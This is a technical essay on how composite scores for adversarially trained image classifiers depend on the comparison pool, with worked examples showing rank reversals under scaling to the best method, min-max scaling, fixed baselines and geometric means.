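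A method that is at least as accurate as another on every measure, and more accurate on at least one, always gets the higher score. This is because scaling multiplies all clean accuracies within a setting by one positive number and all robust accuracies by another. Scaling can change which of two methods scores higher only when each is better on some measure. A method scores exactly 1 only if it has the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy in every setting.

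Low scores are harder to interpret. If the pool includes a normally trained network, that network scores about 0.5 from its high clean accuracy alone, even though it misclassifies nearly every attacked image.

### A worked example on published networks

PRBench is a benchmark of 229 networks covering seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. We can use its tables to compute the score for five adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 with six architectures: five transformers and ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. All the networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

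PGD here is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES weights clean and boundary error separately. MART adds a penalty like the one in TRADES, with more weight on images that the network gets wrong. CLP (clean logit pairing) trains on unmodified images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs before and after an attack. KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues added for PRBench, builds attacked images as TRADES does but trains on them with the ordinary loss.

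| Method | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Score, ResNet-18 | Raw average, six architectures | Score, six architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 0.951 | 63.4% | 0.940 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 0.975 | 63.8% | 0.961 |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 0.948 | 60.9% | 0.920 |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 0.965 | 62.1% | 0.941 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 0.956 | 64.5% | 0.949 |

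On ResNet-18, KL-PGD has the best clean accuracy, 87.55%, and CLP has the best robust accuracy, 49.05%. TRADES scores 83.34/87.55 = 0.952 on clean accuracy and 48.99/49.05 = 0.999 on robust accuracy, for a mean of 0.975. It nearly matches the best robust accuracy and gives up little clean accuracy.

Over all six architectures, KL-PGD has the highest raw average, but TRADES has the highest scaled score. Scaling also reverses the order of CLP and PGD, though their scaled scores are too close for this to be meaningful.

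Scaling reverses the order of the top two methods, KL-PGD and TRADES, because it gives robust accuracy more weight. Compared with TRADES, KL-PGD gains 5.6 clean points on average and loses 4.1 robust points, or about 1.4 clean points gained for each robust point lost. A raw average counts all points equally, which favours KL-PGD. In the scaled score, a robust point is worth between 1.8 and 2.0 clean points, depending on the architecture, which favours TRADES. The best clean accuracies on the six architectures all lie between 85.2% and 89.6%, and the best robust accuracies between 43.6% and 49.1%, so the architectures count about equally with or without scaling, and balancing them does not explain the reversal. Researchers who adopt the score to balance radii or architectures will also give robust accuracy more weight, perhaps without meaning to.

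### PRBench's own composite score

PRBench has a composite score of its own, which uses min–max scaling. For each metric, this subtracts the lowest value in the pool and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

$$\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$$

The worst method on a metric gets 0 and the best gets 1, however close together they are. For metrics where lower is better, such as training time, the lowest value gets 1 and the highest gets 0. The composite score is a weighted sum of these scaled scores.

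With only two methods, min–max scaling reduces to counting wins. A has the better clean accuracy at both radii and B has the better robust accuracy at both, so each scores 0.5 however large the gaps are. With the five methods on ResNet-18, min–max scaling stretches both the 6.08-point range in clean accuracy and the 4.28-point range in robust accuracy to fill the scale from 0 to 1. TRADES leads with 0.65, and CLP and KL-PGD tie at 0.5 because each is the best on one measure and the worst on the other. Scaling to the best separates them, at 0.965 and 0.956, because it doesn't use the lowest value.

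PRBench's composite score combines seven metrics: clean accuracy, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, two measures of probabilistic robustness, two measures of the gap between training and test performance, and training time. Probabilistic robustness, the benchmark's main subject, is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after a random change to the image, rather than the worst possible one. With equal weights, the adversarial training methods rank highest. Zhang and colleagues also publish versions with other weights, since safety-critical systems and consumer products have different requirements.

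Two of the metrics make this ranking less informative than it looks. One is robust accuracy, which is measured under PGD rather than AutoAttack. This matters for CVaR, a method that trains on the most damaging of several random changes. On ResNet-18, CVaR has 33.45% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD but nearly zero under stronger attacks. The PGD accuracies in that table run from 0.0% to 54.08%, so min–max scaling gives CVaR a robustness score of 0.62 even though it fails against stronger attacks.

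The measures of probabilistic robustness also leave out the images that a network misclassifies from the start. With random changes of up to 0.08 per colour value, PGD training scores 97.89% on ResNet-18 and training on random uniform noise scores 90.92%. But the PGD network classifies only 83.83% of the unmodified images correctly, compared with 94.17% for the noise-trained network. Multiplying the figures, which counts every initial mistake as a failure, gives 82.1% for PGD and 85.6% for noise training. This reverses the order at 0.08, the radius that the composite uses. At 0.1 and 0.12, PGD stays ahead on either calculation. The claim that adversarial training also protects against random changes is therefore sound for large changes but doubtful for small ones.

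### A reference from outside the pool

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wanted to average over attacks that have no common unit of size, such as artificial fog, artificial snow, elastic warping and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. A distortion of size 8 may be mild for one attack and severe for another, so they divide a model's accuracy by a measure of how hard the attack is to resist.

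That measure is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A and a distortion size ε, it is the best accuracy under A at that size that adversarial training against A can achieve on a fixed architecture. The architecture is ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The robustness of a model against the attack, called UAR, is then

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

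where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ are six distortion sizes. The mean of the UAR over six attacks, mUAR, is the overall score.

UAR is a ratio of sums, whereas the scaled-to-best score is a mean of ratios. For method A's robust accuracies alone, 46% and 20%, with references of 50% and 24%, the mean of the ratios is 0.877 and the ratio of the sums is 66/74 = 0.892. The ratio of the sums is higher because it weights each radius in proportion to its reference accuracy, which gives 8/255 about two thirds of the weight. Within one attack, UAR therefore gives the easier radii more weight, just as a raw average does, and the division only makes scores comparable across attacks.

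A ratio of sums is more stable in return. Suppose the reference accuracies are 50% at the smaller size and 2% at the larger. One extra point of accuracy at the larger size raises a mean of ratios by 0.25 but a ratio of sums by only 0.02. When accuracies are close to zero, a few images can change a mean of ratios substantially.

Kang and colleagues also select which distortion sizes to test, because too many easy ones would make an attack look weak. The minimum is the largest size at which an adversarially trained network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on unmodified images (within 3 points of 87% on ImageNet-100). The maximum is the smallest size that either pushes an adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or confuses human viewers. They double the size repeatedly from the minimum to the maximum, then keep the six sizes whose reference accuracies are closest to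 those of the ℓ∞ attack. For Gabor noise, a patterned texture, the range from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten candidates. This selection makes the attacks roughly equal in difficulty before any division.

Because Kang and colleagues published the reference values, anyone can compute a UAR with six attack runs and no training. Adding a model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' scores. A UAR can exceed 100, since a model with a better architecture or training method could beat the reference. In their main results, though, even networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack reached a UAR of at most 89.1 on that attack. The reference can come from a different network at each distortion size, so a single network has trouble matching it at every size.

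The UAR does not include clean accuracy. Kang and colleagues report both, and the two measures are more informative together than either is alone. When they raised the ℓ∞ training radius from 4 to 32, the UAR against the ℓ∞ attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8 and clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.8%. The highest mUAR, 50.7, came from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, which had 76.8% clean accuracy. Doubling that network's training radius left mUAR almost unchanged at 50.5 and reduced clean accuracy by 8.5 points.

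### An oracle as the reference

The Defense Optimality Index, from the 2026 study of 30 published models by Scionis and colleagues, divides one area by another. The numerator is the area under a model's robustness curve. The denominator is the area for an imaginary oracle that, for each image separately, is as robust as the most robust model in the pool:

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the curve of the oracle}}$$

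Choosing the best model for each image makes the oracle much stronger than any real model. For example, with two images and two models, suppose the smallest changes that fool model F have sizes 3 and 6, and those that fool model G have sizes 6 and 2. The area under each model's curve is the average of its sizes, which is 4.5 for F and 4 for G. The oracle's sizes are both 6, so its area is 6. F therefore scores 0.75 and G scores 0.67, even though F classifies at least as many images correctly as G at every radius.

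The paper's formula defines the reference by taking the maximum for each image, and the published values use that definition. The abstract instead describes the reference as the maximum robustness in the pool at each perturbation size, which would be the upper edge of all the curves. F would score 1 against that reference.

No model comes close to 1. These are the highest values for each norm, in percent:

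| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 87.7 | 83.9 |
| ℓ2 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| ℓ1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| ℓ0 (number of changed values) | 72.2 | 73.8 |

The CIFAR-10 network that scores 87.7 on the index under ℓ∞ has 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Two others have slightly higher robust accuracy, 67.9% and 67.8%, but lower index scores, 83.8 and 83.7. The 87.7 network is in the bottom half under each of the other norms. It may be impossible for any single network to match the oracle on every image at once, so a better network might not be able to close the remaining 12.3 points.

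Scionis and colleagues warn that the index is relative to the pool. It also depends on the norm, the strength of the attacks and the variety of the models. Adding a model can only raise the oracle, so it can lower the existing models' scores but never raise them. Stronger attacks can move a score in either direction, because they shrink both the model's area and the oracle's. Under ℓ0, one CIFAR-10 network's score rose from 60.8 to 64.6 when the attack budget tripled. The attacks found smaller successful changes, but they reduced the oracle's area by a larger proportion than the network's.

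The dependence on the pool affects the index's values more than its rankings. Within one norm and dataset, every model has the same denominator, so the index ranks models exactly as their areas do. Adding a model changes the denominator for all of them, so their order stays the same. With the scaled-to-best score, adding a method can reverse the order of two existing methods, because the score adds ratios with different denominators and the new method may change only some of them. Averaging the index over norms would create the same problem, but Scionis and colleagues do not do this.

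Their remedy for the shifting values is to fix the pool and publish it, so that everyone measures new models against the same oracle. The reference is then external, like that of Kang and colleagues. Scores are also no longer limited to 1, because a new model outside the pool could have a larger area than the oracle.

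## What does scaling to the best method distort?

Every scaled score depends on the best results in the comparison pool, so adding a new method can reverse the order of two old ones. A single addition can move method B, which scored 0.933, ahead of method A, which scored 0.938.

### A third method enters

Let method C have 94% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and 90% and 0% at 16/255. Methods like this do occur. Single-step training sometimes collapses, and the resulting network labels unmodified images well but fails on almost every image under a stronger attack. (The normally trained network that many papers include as a baseline is similar, except that its clean accuracy would be the same in both rows.)

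C raises the best clean accuracy from 86% to 94% at 8/255 and from 70% to 90% at 16/255. The best robust accuracies stay at 50% and 24%. The ratios are now:

| Method | Radius | Clean ratio | Robust ratio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/255 | 86/94 = 0.915 | 46/50 = 0.920 | 0.917 |
| B | 8/255 | 80/94 = 0.851 | 50/50 = 1 | 0.926 |
| C | 8/255 | 94/94 = 1 | 0/50 = 0 | 0.500 |
| A | 16/255 | 70/90 = 0.778 | 20/24 = 0.833 | 0.806 |
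| B | 16/255 | 56/90 = 0.622 | 24/24 = 1 | 0.811 |
| C | 16/255 | 90/90 = 1 | 0/24 = 0 | 0.500 |

Averaged over the two radii, A scores 0.862, B 0.868 and C 0.500. B now leads, although the networks A and B and their accuracies have not changed. The margin is under 0.01 both times, so a careful reader might call both results a tie. But a researcher who recommends the top scorer would choose A if the table leaves out C and B if it includes C.

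C also gets half the maximum score from its clean accuracy alone, as a normally trained network would. At 16/255, a method with 49% clean and 10% robust accuracy would score 0.48 and rank below C. Measures that don't score clean accuracy separately avoid this. A normally trained network with 86.7% clean accuracy gets 7.3 out of 100 on Kang and colleagues' UAR against the ℓ∞ attack. A network with no robust accuracy at 8/255 gets 1.3 out of 100 on Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index under ℓ∞.

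### The implied weight

To see why A and B change places, we can rewrite the score at a single radius as a weighted average of the two accuracies. Multiplying every method's score by the same positive number does not change their order, and a suitable choice of that number turns the score into

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{clean}+\pi\times\text{robust},\qquad \pi=\frac{\text{best clean}}{\text{best clean}+\text{best robust}}$$

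π is the weight on robust accuracy. At 8/255, without C, it is 86/(86 + 50) = 0.632, which is equivalent to an exchange rate of 1.72 clean points per robust point.

A and B tie when A's lead in clean accuracy, multiplied by 1 − π, equals B's lead in robust accuracy, multiplied by π. B ranks first when π is above this break-even value, and A when it is below. At 8/255, A leads by 6 clean points and B by 4 robust points, so the break-even value is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.600. At 16/255, the leads are 14 and 4 points, so it is 14/(14 + 4) = 0.778.

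| Radius | π without C | π with C | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.632 | 0.653 | 0.600 |
| 16/255 | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.778 |

At 8/255, π is above the break-even value with or without C, so B leads either way. At 16/255, adding C raises π above the break-even value, so B leads by 0.006, whereas A led by 0.017 without C.

A new method could reverse the overall order without going this far. At 16/255 alone, B overtakes A once the best clean accuracy exceeds 84%. For the average over both radii, 77% at 16/255 is enough if the new method also has 94% at 8/255, because B's lead at 8/255 then outweighs A's remaining lead at 16/255.

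Nobody chose 0.745 or 0.789 as the right weight for robust accuracy. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) gives the implied weighting of individual results as one reason why MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computer systems train neural networks, has no single summary score. *BenchScope* (2026) tested 10,000 random sets of weights on a leaderboard that combines six language-model benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. Random weights vary far more than π does when one method joins a pool, so reversals like the one between A and B should be rarer.

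### Which additions matter?

A new method changes existing scores only if it sets a new best result in some setting. Raising the best clean accuracy increases π, which favours the more robust of two existing methods, while raising the best robust accuracy decreases π, which favours the one with higher clean accuracy. Anyone who expects a strong new defence to raise the standard for robustness would expect the opposite. For A and B at 8/255, a new method with 58% robust accuracy that did not set a new best clean accuracy would bring π just below 0.600 and put A ahead.

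The same arithmetic can show that a ranking is safe from the addition of a defenceless network. For the five methods on ResNet-18 in the PRBench example, the best clean accuracy of 87.55% and the best robust accuracy of 49.05% give a π of 0.641. PGD would overtake KL-PGD if π rose past 0.703, the nearest break-even value above. Raising π that far would require a clean accuracy of 116%, so no defenceless network can change the order of these five. A new method with 62% robust accuracy could change it, by lowering π past 0.587, the nearest break-even value below, and putting KL-PGD ahead of CLP.

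An existing leader can move other methods' scores in the same way. Suppose C is absent and B's robust accuracy at 16/255 improves from 24% to 30%. B's score stays at 0.933, because its robust ratio there was already 1, while A's score falls from 0.938 to 0.897. Someone comparing the old and new tables would see no progress by B and a decline by A, although B improved and A stayed the same. A's score could fall even if its developers had improved the method. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, mentions the related drawback that a method is harder to optimise independently when the error measure depends on normalisation.

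### Reversals in other benchmarks

Researchers who compare the speed of mathematical software have long had this problem. They often use performance profiles, which show, for every factor f, the share of problems that a program solves within f times the fastest program's time. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, timed three programs on 207 least-squares problems. One was fastest on 59% of them. Of the other two, diag had the higher profile at every factor up to 5, and mi35 looked like the worst of the three. When they removed the fastest program and redrew the profiles, mi35 had the higher profile at factors up to 10.

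They also give a small artificial example, in which the numbers are solution times and the letters are changed here to avoid confusion with our methods:

| Program | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

With X in the pool, Z is within twice the best time on three of the five problems, and Y is on two. Without X, Y is within twice the best time on all five, and Z is still within it on three.

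The AlgoPerf benchmark, which compares algorithms for training neural networks by the time each takes to reach a target on a set of tasks, turns such profiles into a score. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) defines the score as the area under the performance profile up to a factor of 4, divided by 3. This is the same as averaging credits across tasks, where the fastest algorithm on a task gets 1, an algorithm that takes twice as long gets 2/3, and one that takes at least four times as long gets 0. On the five problems above, Z scores 0.467 and Y scores 0.453 when X is in the pool. Without X, the order reverses, with Y at 0.900 and Z at 0.556. Y is four times as fast as Z on problems 4 and 5, but X is so fast there that Y earns a total of only half a credit on the two.

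Dividing by the best result can cause this kind of reversal, but whether it does also depends on how the formula converts times into credit. If we average the fastest time divided by each program's own time, Y leads with or without X.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out that the AlgoPerf score depends on the pool, while using it both to choose settings for each algorithm and to compare the algorithms. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) later used the same scoring in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* to rank 13 submissions on nine tasks.

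*From Variability to Stability* (Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues, 2024) tested eight rules for combining the results of 11 recommendation algorithms on 30 datasets. The area under the performance profile and one other rule failed a test that added a new best method. Yet the same algorithm came first under all eight rules, which disagreed only about the lower places. A method with a large enough lead comes first whichever rule is used, but the order of methods as close as A and B depends on the rule.

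Jing and Liu formally define this fault in *Absolute Ranking* (2024). A way of comparing algorithms has the fault if how it ranks two algorithms against each other can change when others are added or removed. Their example uses average ranks, so not dividing scores isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports reversals in rank-based comparisons of language models for 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

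Gould and Scott suggest repairing the ranking by finding the best method, removing it, recomputing the scores for the rest, and repeating. Shevchenko and colleagues also tested this version, and it passed where the plain area had failed. It would not help A, however. With C in the pool, B has the highest score and is removed first. A then beats C, so the final order is B, A, C. The repair removes the influence of the overall winner, but the distortion here comes from C, which ranks last. Removing the lowest scorer first would work here, since A leads again once C is gone.

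### When even the best method nearly fails

As the radius grows, the best robust accuracy, which is the denominator of the robust ratio, falls faster than the best clean accuracy. One point of robust accuracy therefore adds more to a method's robust ratio at 16/255, where the best value is 24%, than at 8/255, where it is 50% (0.042 compared with 0.020). This is also why π is higher at the larger radius. The same formula gives robust accuracy 63% of the weight at 8/255 and 74% at 16/255.

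The effect becomes extreme at still larger radii. Researchers scale scores to keep easy settings from dominating, but the hardest settings can then dominate instead. Add a third radius to the comparison of A and B, without C, and suppose that both methods have 45% clean accuracy there, while A has 3% robust accuracy and B has 4%. One robust point now counts as much as 45/4 = 11.25 clean points. A's overall score is 0.917 and B's is 0.955, so one point, or ten images in a test set of 1,000, reverses the order and gives B a much larger lead than A ever had, even though both methods have practically failed at this radius. A raw average of the six accuracies would favour A, by 45.0% to 43.2%.

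Useless classifiers also score well at large radii. De Jorge and colleagues reported 40.2% clean and 15.3% robust accuracy for N-FGSM at 24/255. If those were the best values in a pool, a classifier that always gives the same answer, with 10% on both measures, would have a robust ratio of 0.65 and a score of 0.45. If every method's robust accuracy is zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the researcher must either drop that radius or invent a rule for it.

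### Accuracy or error?

A model with 80% accuracy has 20% error, and the two numbers carry the same information. Scaling them gives different results.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that learn from tables of data, reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's error. Subtracting improvability from 100% gives the best error divided by the method's own error, which is scaling to the best method applied to error. The table below applies it to our methods, along with min–max scaling, which sets the worst method in each setting to 0 and the best to 1.

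| Scaling | Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ÷ best accuracy | A, B | 0.938 | 0.933 | – |
| Accuracy ÷ best accuracy | A, B, C | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.500 |
| Best error ÷ error | A, B | 0.969 | 0.845 | – |
| Best error ÷ error | A, B, C | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.815 |
| Min–max | A, B | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| Min–max | A, B, C | 0.648 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When we scale errors, C ranks first even though its robust error is 100% at both radii. It has the lowest clean error, 6% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255, while A's is more than twice as high at the smaller radius and three times as high at the larger. The best robust errors are 50% and 76%, so dividing them by C's still gives C robust ratios of 0.50 and 0.76. Clean errors are small, so small differences between them have a large effect on the ratios.

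Adding C helps A under min–max scaling but hurts it under scaling to the best. C's robust accuracy of 0% becomes the new minimum, which raises A's scaled robust accuracy from 0 to nearly B's. B still has the lowest clean accuracy and scores 0 on it, so A and B no longer tie and A moves ahead.

Several recent benchmarks use min–max scaling and warn about its limits. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, notes that its scores depend on the range of results in each setting. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, describes its normalised scores as suitable for comparisons within the benchmark, not as absolute measures of performance. Even those comparisons can depend on which other models are in the benchmark, as A and B show.

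### The best of several noisy results

Measured accuracy varies by chance between training runs and between sets of test images. The highest of several measured accuracies is on average higher than the true accuracy of the best method, because a method is more likely to score highest when chance raises its result.

Suppose ten methods all have a true robust accuracy of 24%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 25.5% on average, so a typical method gets a robust ratio of about 0.94 even though all ten are equally robust. With twenty such methods, the highest is about 25.9% on average and the typical ratio falls to 0.93. Scores therefore tend to fall as more methods are compared, even if the added methods are no better than the rest. The bias is smaller if the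 errors are correlated, as they will be to some extent when all methods are tested on the same images.

The same chance variation matters less when the denominator is large. If the ten methods share a true clean accuracy of 70% and vary by the same amount, the typical clean ratio is 0.98. Chance therefore inflates the robust maximum by a larger proportion than the clean maximum, which lowers π slightly, here from 0.745 to 0.737.

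Entering several versions of a method gives it more chances to set the maximum. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, counts the default and tuned versions of a model as two models when it normalises scores. *TML-Bench* takes the median of five runs before scaling, which reduces noise. It then keeps each model's best scaled result from three time budgets, which reintroduces some upward bias.

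In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) find the model with the lowest average error on each TabArena dataset, then test whether it is significantly better than each of the others across repeated splits of the data. Any model it does not significantly beat shares the top place, so the comparison does not rely on a single noisy winner. They admit that a non-significant result does not prove two models equal, because there may be too few repetitions to detect a real difference.

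Their results also show that an average tends to favour steady models. They added an imaginary model that ranks sixth on every dataset, and it came first on two of the leaderboard's measures. Another, which ranks first on just over half of the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. Scaled-to-best averages can favour steady methods in a similar way. In the ResNet-18 example, TRADES had the highest score, 0.975, although neither its clean nor its robust accuracy was the best. Such an average suits someone who wants a safe default, but the best method at a known radius may rank much lower.

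### A mean of ratios or a ratio of sums?

Instead of averaging ratios, we could add up a method's accuracies over the radii, as in the UAR, divide by the sum of the best accuracies, and only then average the clean and robust results. With C in the pool, the calculation for A is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{86+70}{94+90}+\frac{46+20}{50+24}\right)=0.8699$$

and the same calculation gives 0.8696 for B. A stays ahead, by 0.0003, whereas the mean of ratios puts B ahead by 0.007. The two calculations name different winners from the same table.

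They differ because a ratio of sums uses one weight π for all radii. With C in the pool, π is 184/(184 + 74) = 0.713. Over both radii, A leads by 20 clean points and B by 8 robust points, so the break-even value is 20/28 = 0.714. π is just below that, so A still wins. If C's clean accuracy at 16/255 were 92% instead of 90%, B would win by this calculation too. A ratio of sums is more stable when accuracies are close to zero, but nobody chose its weight either, and that weight still changes with the pool of methods.

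### Better scores for worse networks

Researchers who test several architectures usually scale each architecture's results to the highest scores on that architecture. This is reasonable for choosing a training method, but the scaled scores can't be used to compare architectures.

Suppose a method reaches 77% clean and 37% robust accuracy on a small network, where the best values in the pool are 78% and 38%. Its score is 0.980. On a large network, it reaches 84% and 46%, but the best values are 88% and 50%, so its score is 0.937. The method gains 7 clean points and 9 robust points on the large network, but its score is lower. If both results were scaled to the large network's best values, the small network's score would be 0.808.

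For this reason, Kang and colleagues recommend using the reference values from one fixed architecture even when the defence under test uses another. Here too, the right choice depends on the question, since a method can score well against a common reference simply because it uses a better network.

### What relative scores get right, and what a fixed pool adds

*MultiTab* (2025), another benchmark for tabular data, gives the main reason for using relative scores, which is that a model should not look bad because its datasets were hard. Each model is therefore compared only with others on the same data. Scaling to the best method removes the effect of difficulty completely in one case, when a harder setting multiplies every method's accuracy by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

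Greater difficulty does not always reduce robust accuracies proportionally. Between 8/255 and 16/255, A and B both lose 26 points, so B's lead stays at 4 points, but A's robust ratio falls from 0.920 to 0.833, as if A had dropped further behind. Equal proportions also don't always represent equal achievements. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every AlgoPerf target 10% easier, a baseline algorithm reached the new target in about 5% of its original time on one task and about 75% on another.

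Publishing a fixed pool prevents later entries from changing old scores. If the pool is A and B, adding C leaves their scores at 0.938 and 0.933 and so cannot reverse their order. The value of π at each radius becomes a published constant, so different papers can compare their results. With a fixed pool, an improvement by the leader also raises the leader's own score.

Freezing the pool does not make the weights any better justified. If the organisers had included C from the start, B would be permanently ahead of A, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the two pools. Freezing also makes lucky results and tiny denominators in the original pool permanent. Measured against A and B alone, C's clean ratios are 94/86 = 1.09 and 90/70 = 1.29, so its score rises from 0.500 to 0.595 even though it still has no robust accuracy at either radius.

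## Do fixed references, geometric means or ranks work better?

Scaling to the best method lets C, which has no robust accuracy, decide whether A or B ranks first. Other rules avoid this, but they have weaknesses of their own, which we can test on the same accuracies:

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 46% | 70% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 56% | 24% |
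| C | 94% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

### Dividing by one fixed model

We could divide every accuracy by that of one fixed baseline model and average the ratios. C's results then don't enter the scores of A and B, so adding C can't change their order. With A as the baseline, A scores 1 by definition and B scores

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{80}{86}+\frac{50}{46}+\frac{56}{70}+\frac{24}{20}\right)=1.004$$

so B wins. With B as the baseline, B scores 1 and A scores

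$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{86}{80}+\frac{46}{50}+\frac{70}{56}+\frac{20}{24}\right)=1.020$$

so A wins. Each method loses when it is the baseline.

This follows from the arithmetic of ratios. If B has r times A's accuracy on a measure, A has 1/r times B's, and r + 1/r is never less than 2. The two scores, here 1.004 and 1.020, therefore always average at least 1. This means that both methods can lose when used as the baseline, as they do here, but at most one can win. Using the older method as the baseline therefore never harms the new method's standing against it, and usually helps a little.

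The baseline also determines how many points of clean accuracy count as much as one point of robust accuracy. At 16/255, the number is 70/20 = 3.5 if A is the baseline and 56/24 = 2.3 if B is. It would be 190 if the baseline were a normally trained network with 95% clean and 0.5% robust accuracy. C cannot be the baseline because its robust accuracy is zero.

In a 1986 paper on computer benchmarks, *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean instead.

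Averages of ratios to a baseline remained in use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The classifier's score is the mean of the 15 ratios. The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and they write that "any baseline will do".

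For a single corruption, this is true of the order, because every classifier's error is divided by the same number. For the average over 15 corruptions, whether it is true depends on the classifiers. The seven networks in their main table stay in the same order whichever of the seven is used as the baseline. Their order is mostly the same across corruptions, and the best of them, ResNet-50, has the lowest error on all 15. Adversarial training methods are a harder case because one method can be better on one measure and worse on the other, as with A and B.

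A fixed baseline also requires everyone to use the same values for it. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so it states where its AlexNet values come from. It also reports the plain average error, which needs no baseline.

### Geometric means and the reference

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Write $x_s$ for a method's accuracy on measure s and $r_s$ for any positive reference value. Then

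$$\left(\prod_{s=1}^{n}\frac{x_s}{r_s}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_{s=1}^{n}x_s\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{s=1}^{n}r_s\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every method, so it cannot affect their order. We get the same ranking if we divide by A's accuracies, by B's or by the best in the pool, or if we don't divide at all. A geometric mean would therefore also stop C from reversing the order of A and B in the scaled-to-best score.

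Without any division, A's geometric mean is 48.5%, B's is 48.2% and C's is 0. A leads with or without C.

A drawback of the geometric mean is that small accuracies influence it very strongly. It responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, even though on a test set of 1,000 images the first takes 20 more correct answers and the second takes 400. Small accuracies are also less precise relative to their size. On the same test set, a measured 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, over a fifth of its value, while a measured 50% has one of 1.6 points, about 3% of its value.

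Adding the very large radius from the previous section, where A has 3% robust accuracy and B has 4%, also reverses the order of the geometric means. A's was 0.7% higher than B's, but with this radius B's is 4% higher than A's.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other results are. This seems fair for C, but a strong method that fails completely at one extreme radius would also score zero. Researchers can add a small constant to every accuracy, but the score then depends on the size of the constant. C gets 9.6 if we add one percentage point and 3.0 if we add a tenth of a point. The proof above also no longer applies if we add the constant after dividing by a reference.

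The choice between accuracy and error still matters. The geometric means of the four error rates are 36.7% for A, 42.8% for B and 27.8% for C. Lower is better, so C, which has no defence, comes first, as it did when we scaled errors to the best.

### Raw averages and worst cases

The plain average of the four accuracies is 55.5% for A, 52.5% for B and 46.0% for C. It needs no reference, and adding a method to the pool can't change the order of the others. It counts one clean point the same as one robust point, so C scores only 6.5 points below B.

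The list of settings then acts as a set of weights. Clean accuracy has half the weight here because each method trains a new network for each radius. If a researcher tests one network on clean images and at four radii, clean accuracy has a fifth of the weight. Settings that largely repeat each other count more than once. *BenchScope* reports that two parts of a six-part language-model leaderboard ranked models almost identically. Removing one of them moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. The choice of parts affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

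Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much uneven gaps between methods can distort a raw average. They considered replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shouldn't change which model is better at a task, but it shrinks the gaps between scores, so the task has less influence on the average. They searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most, while leaving at least 10% of the answers in each task intact. The largest change in any model's rank was 18% to 71% of the maximum possible, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary differences in difficulty should change the ranking less, because they searched for the worst case.

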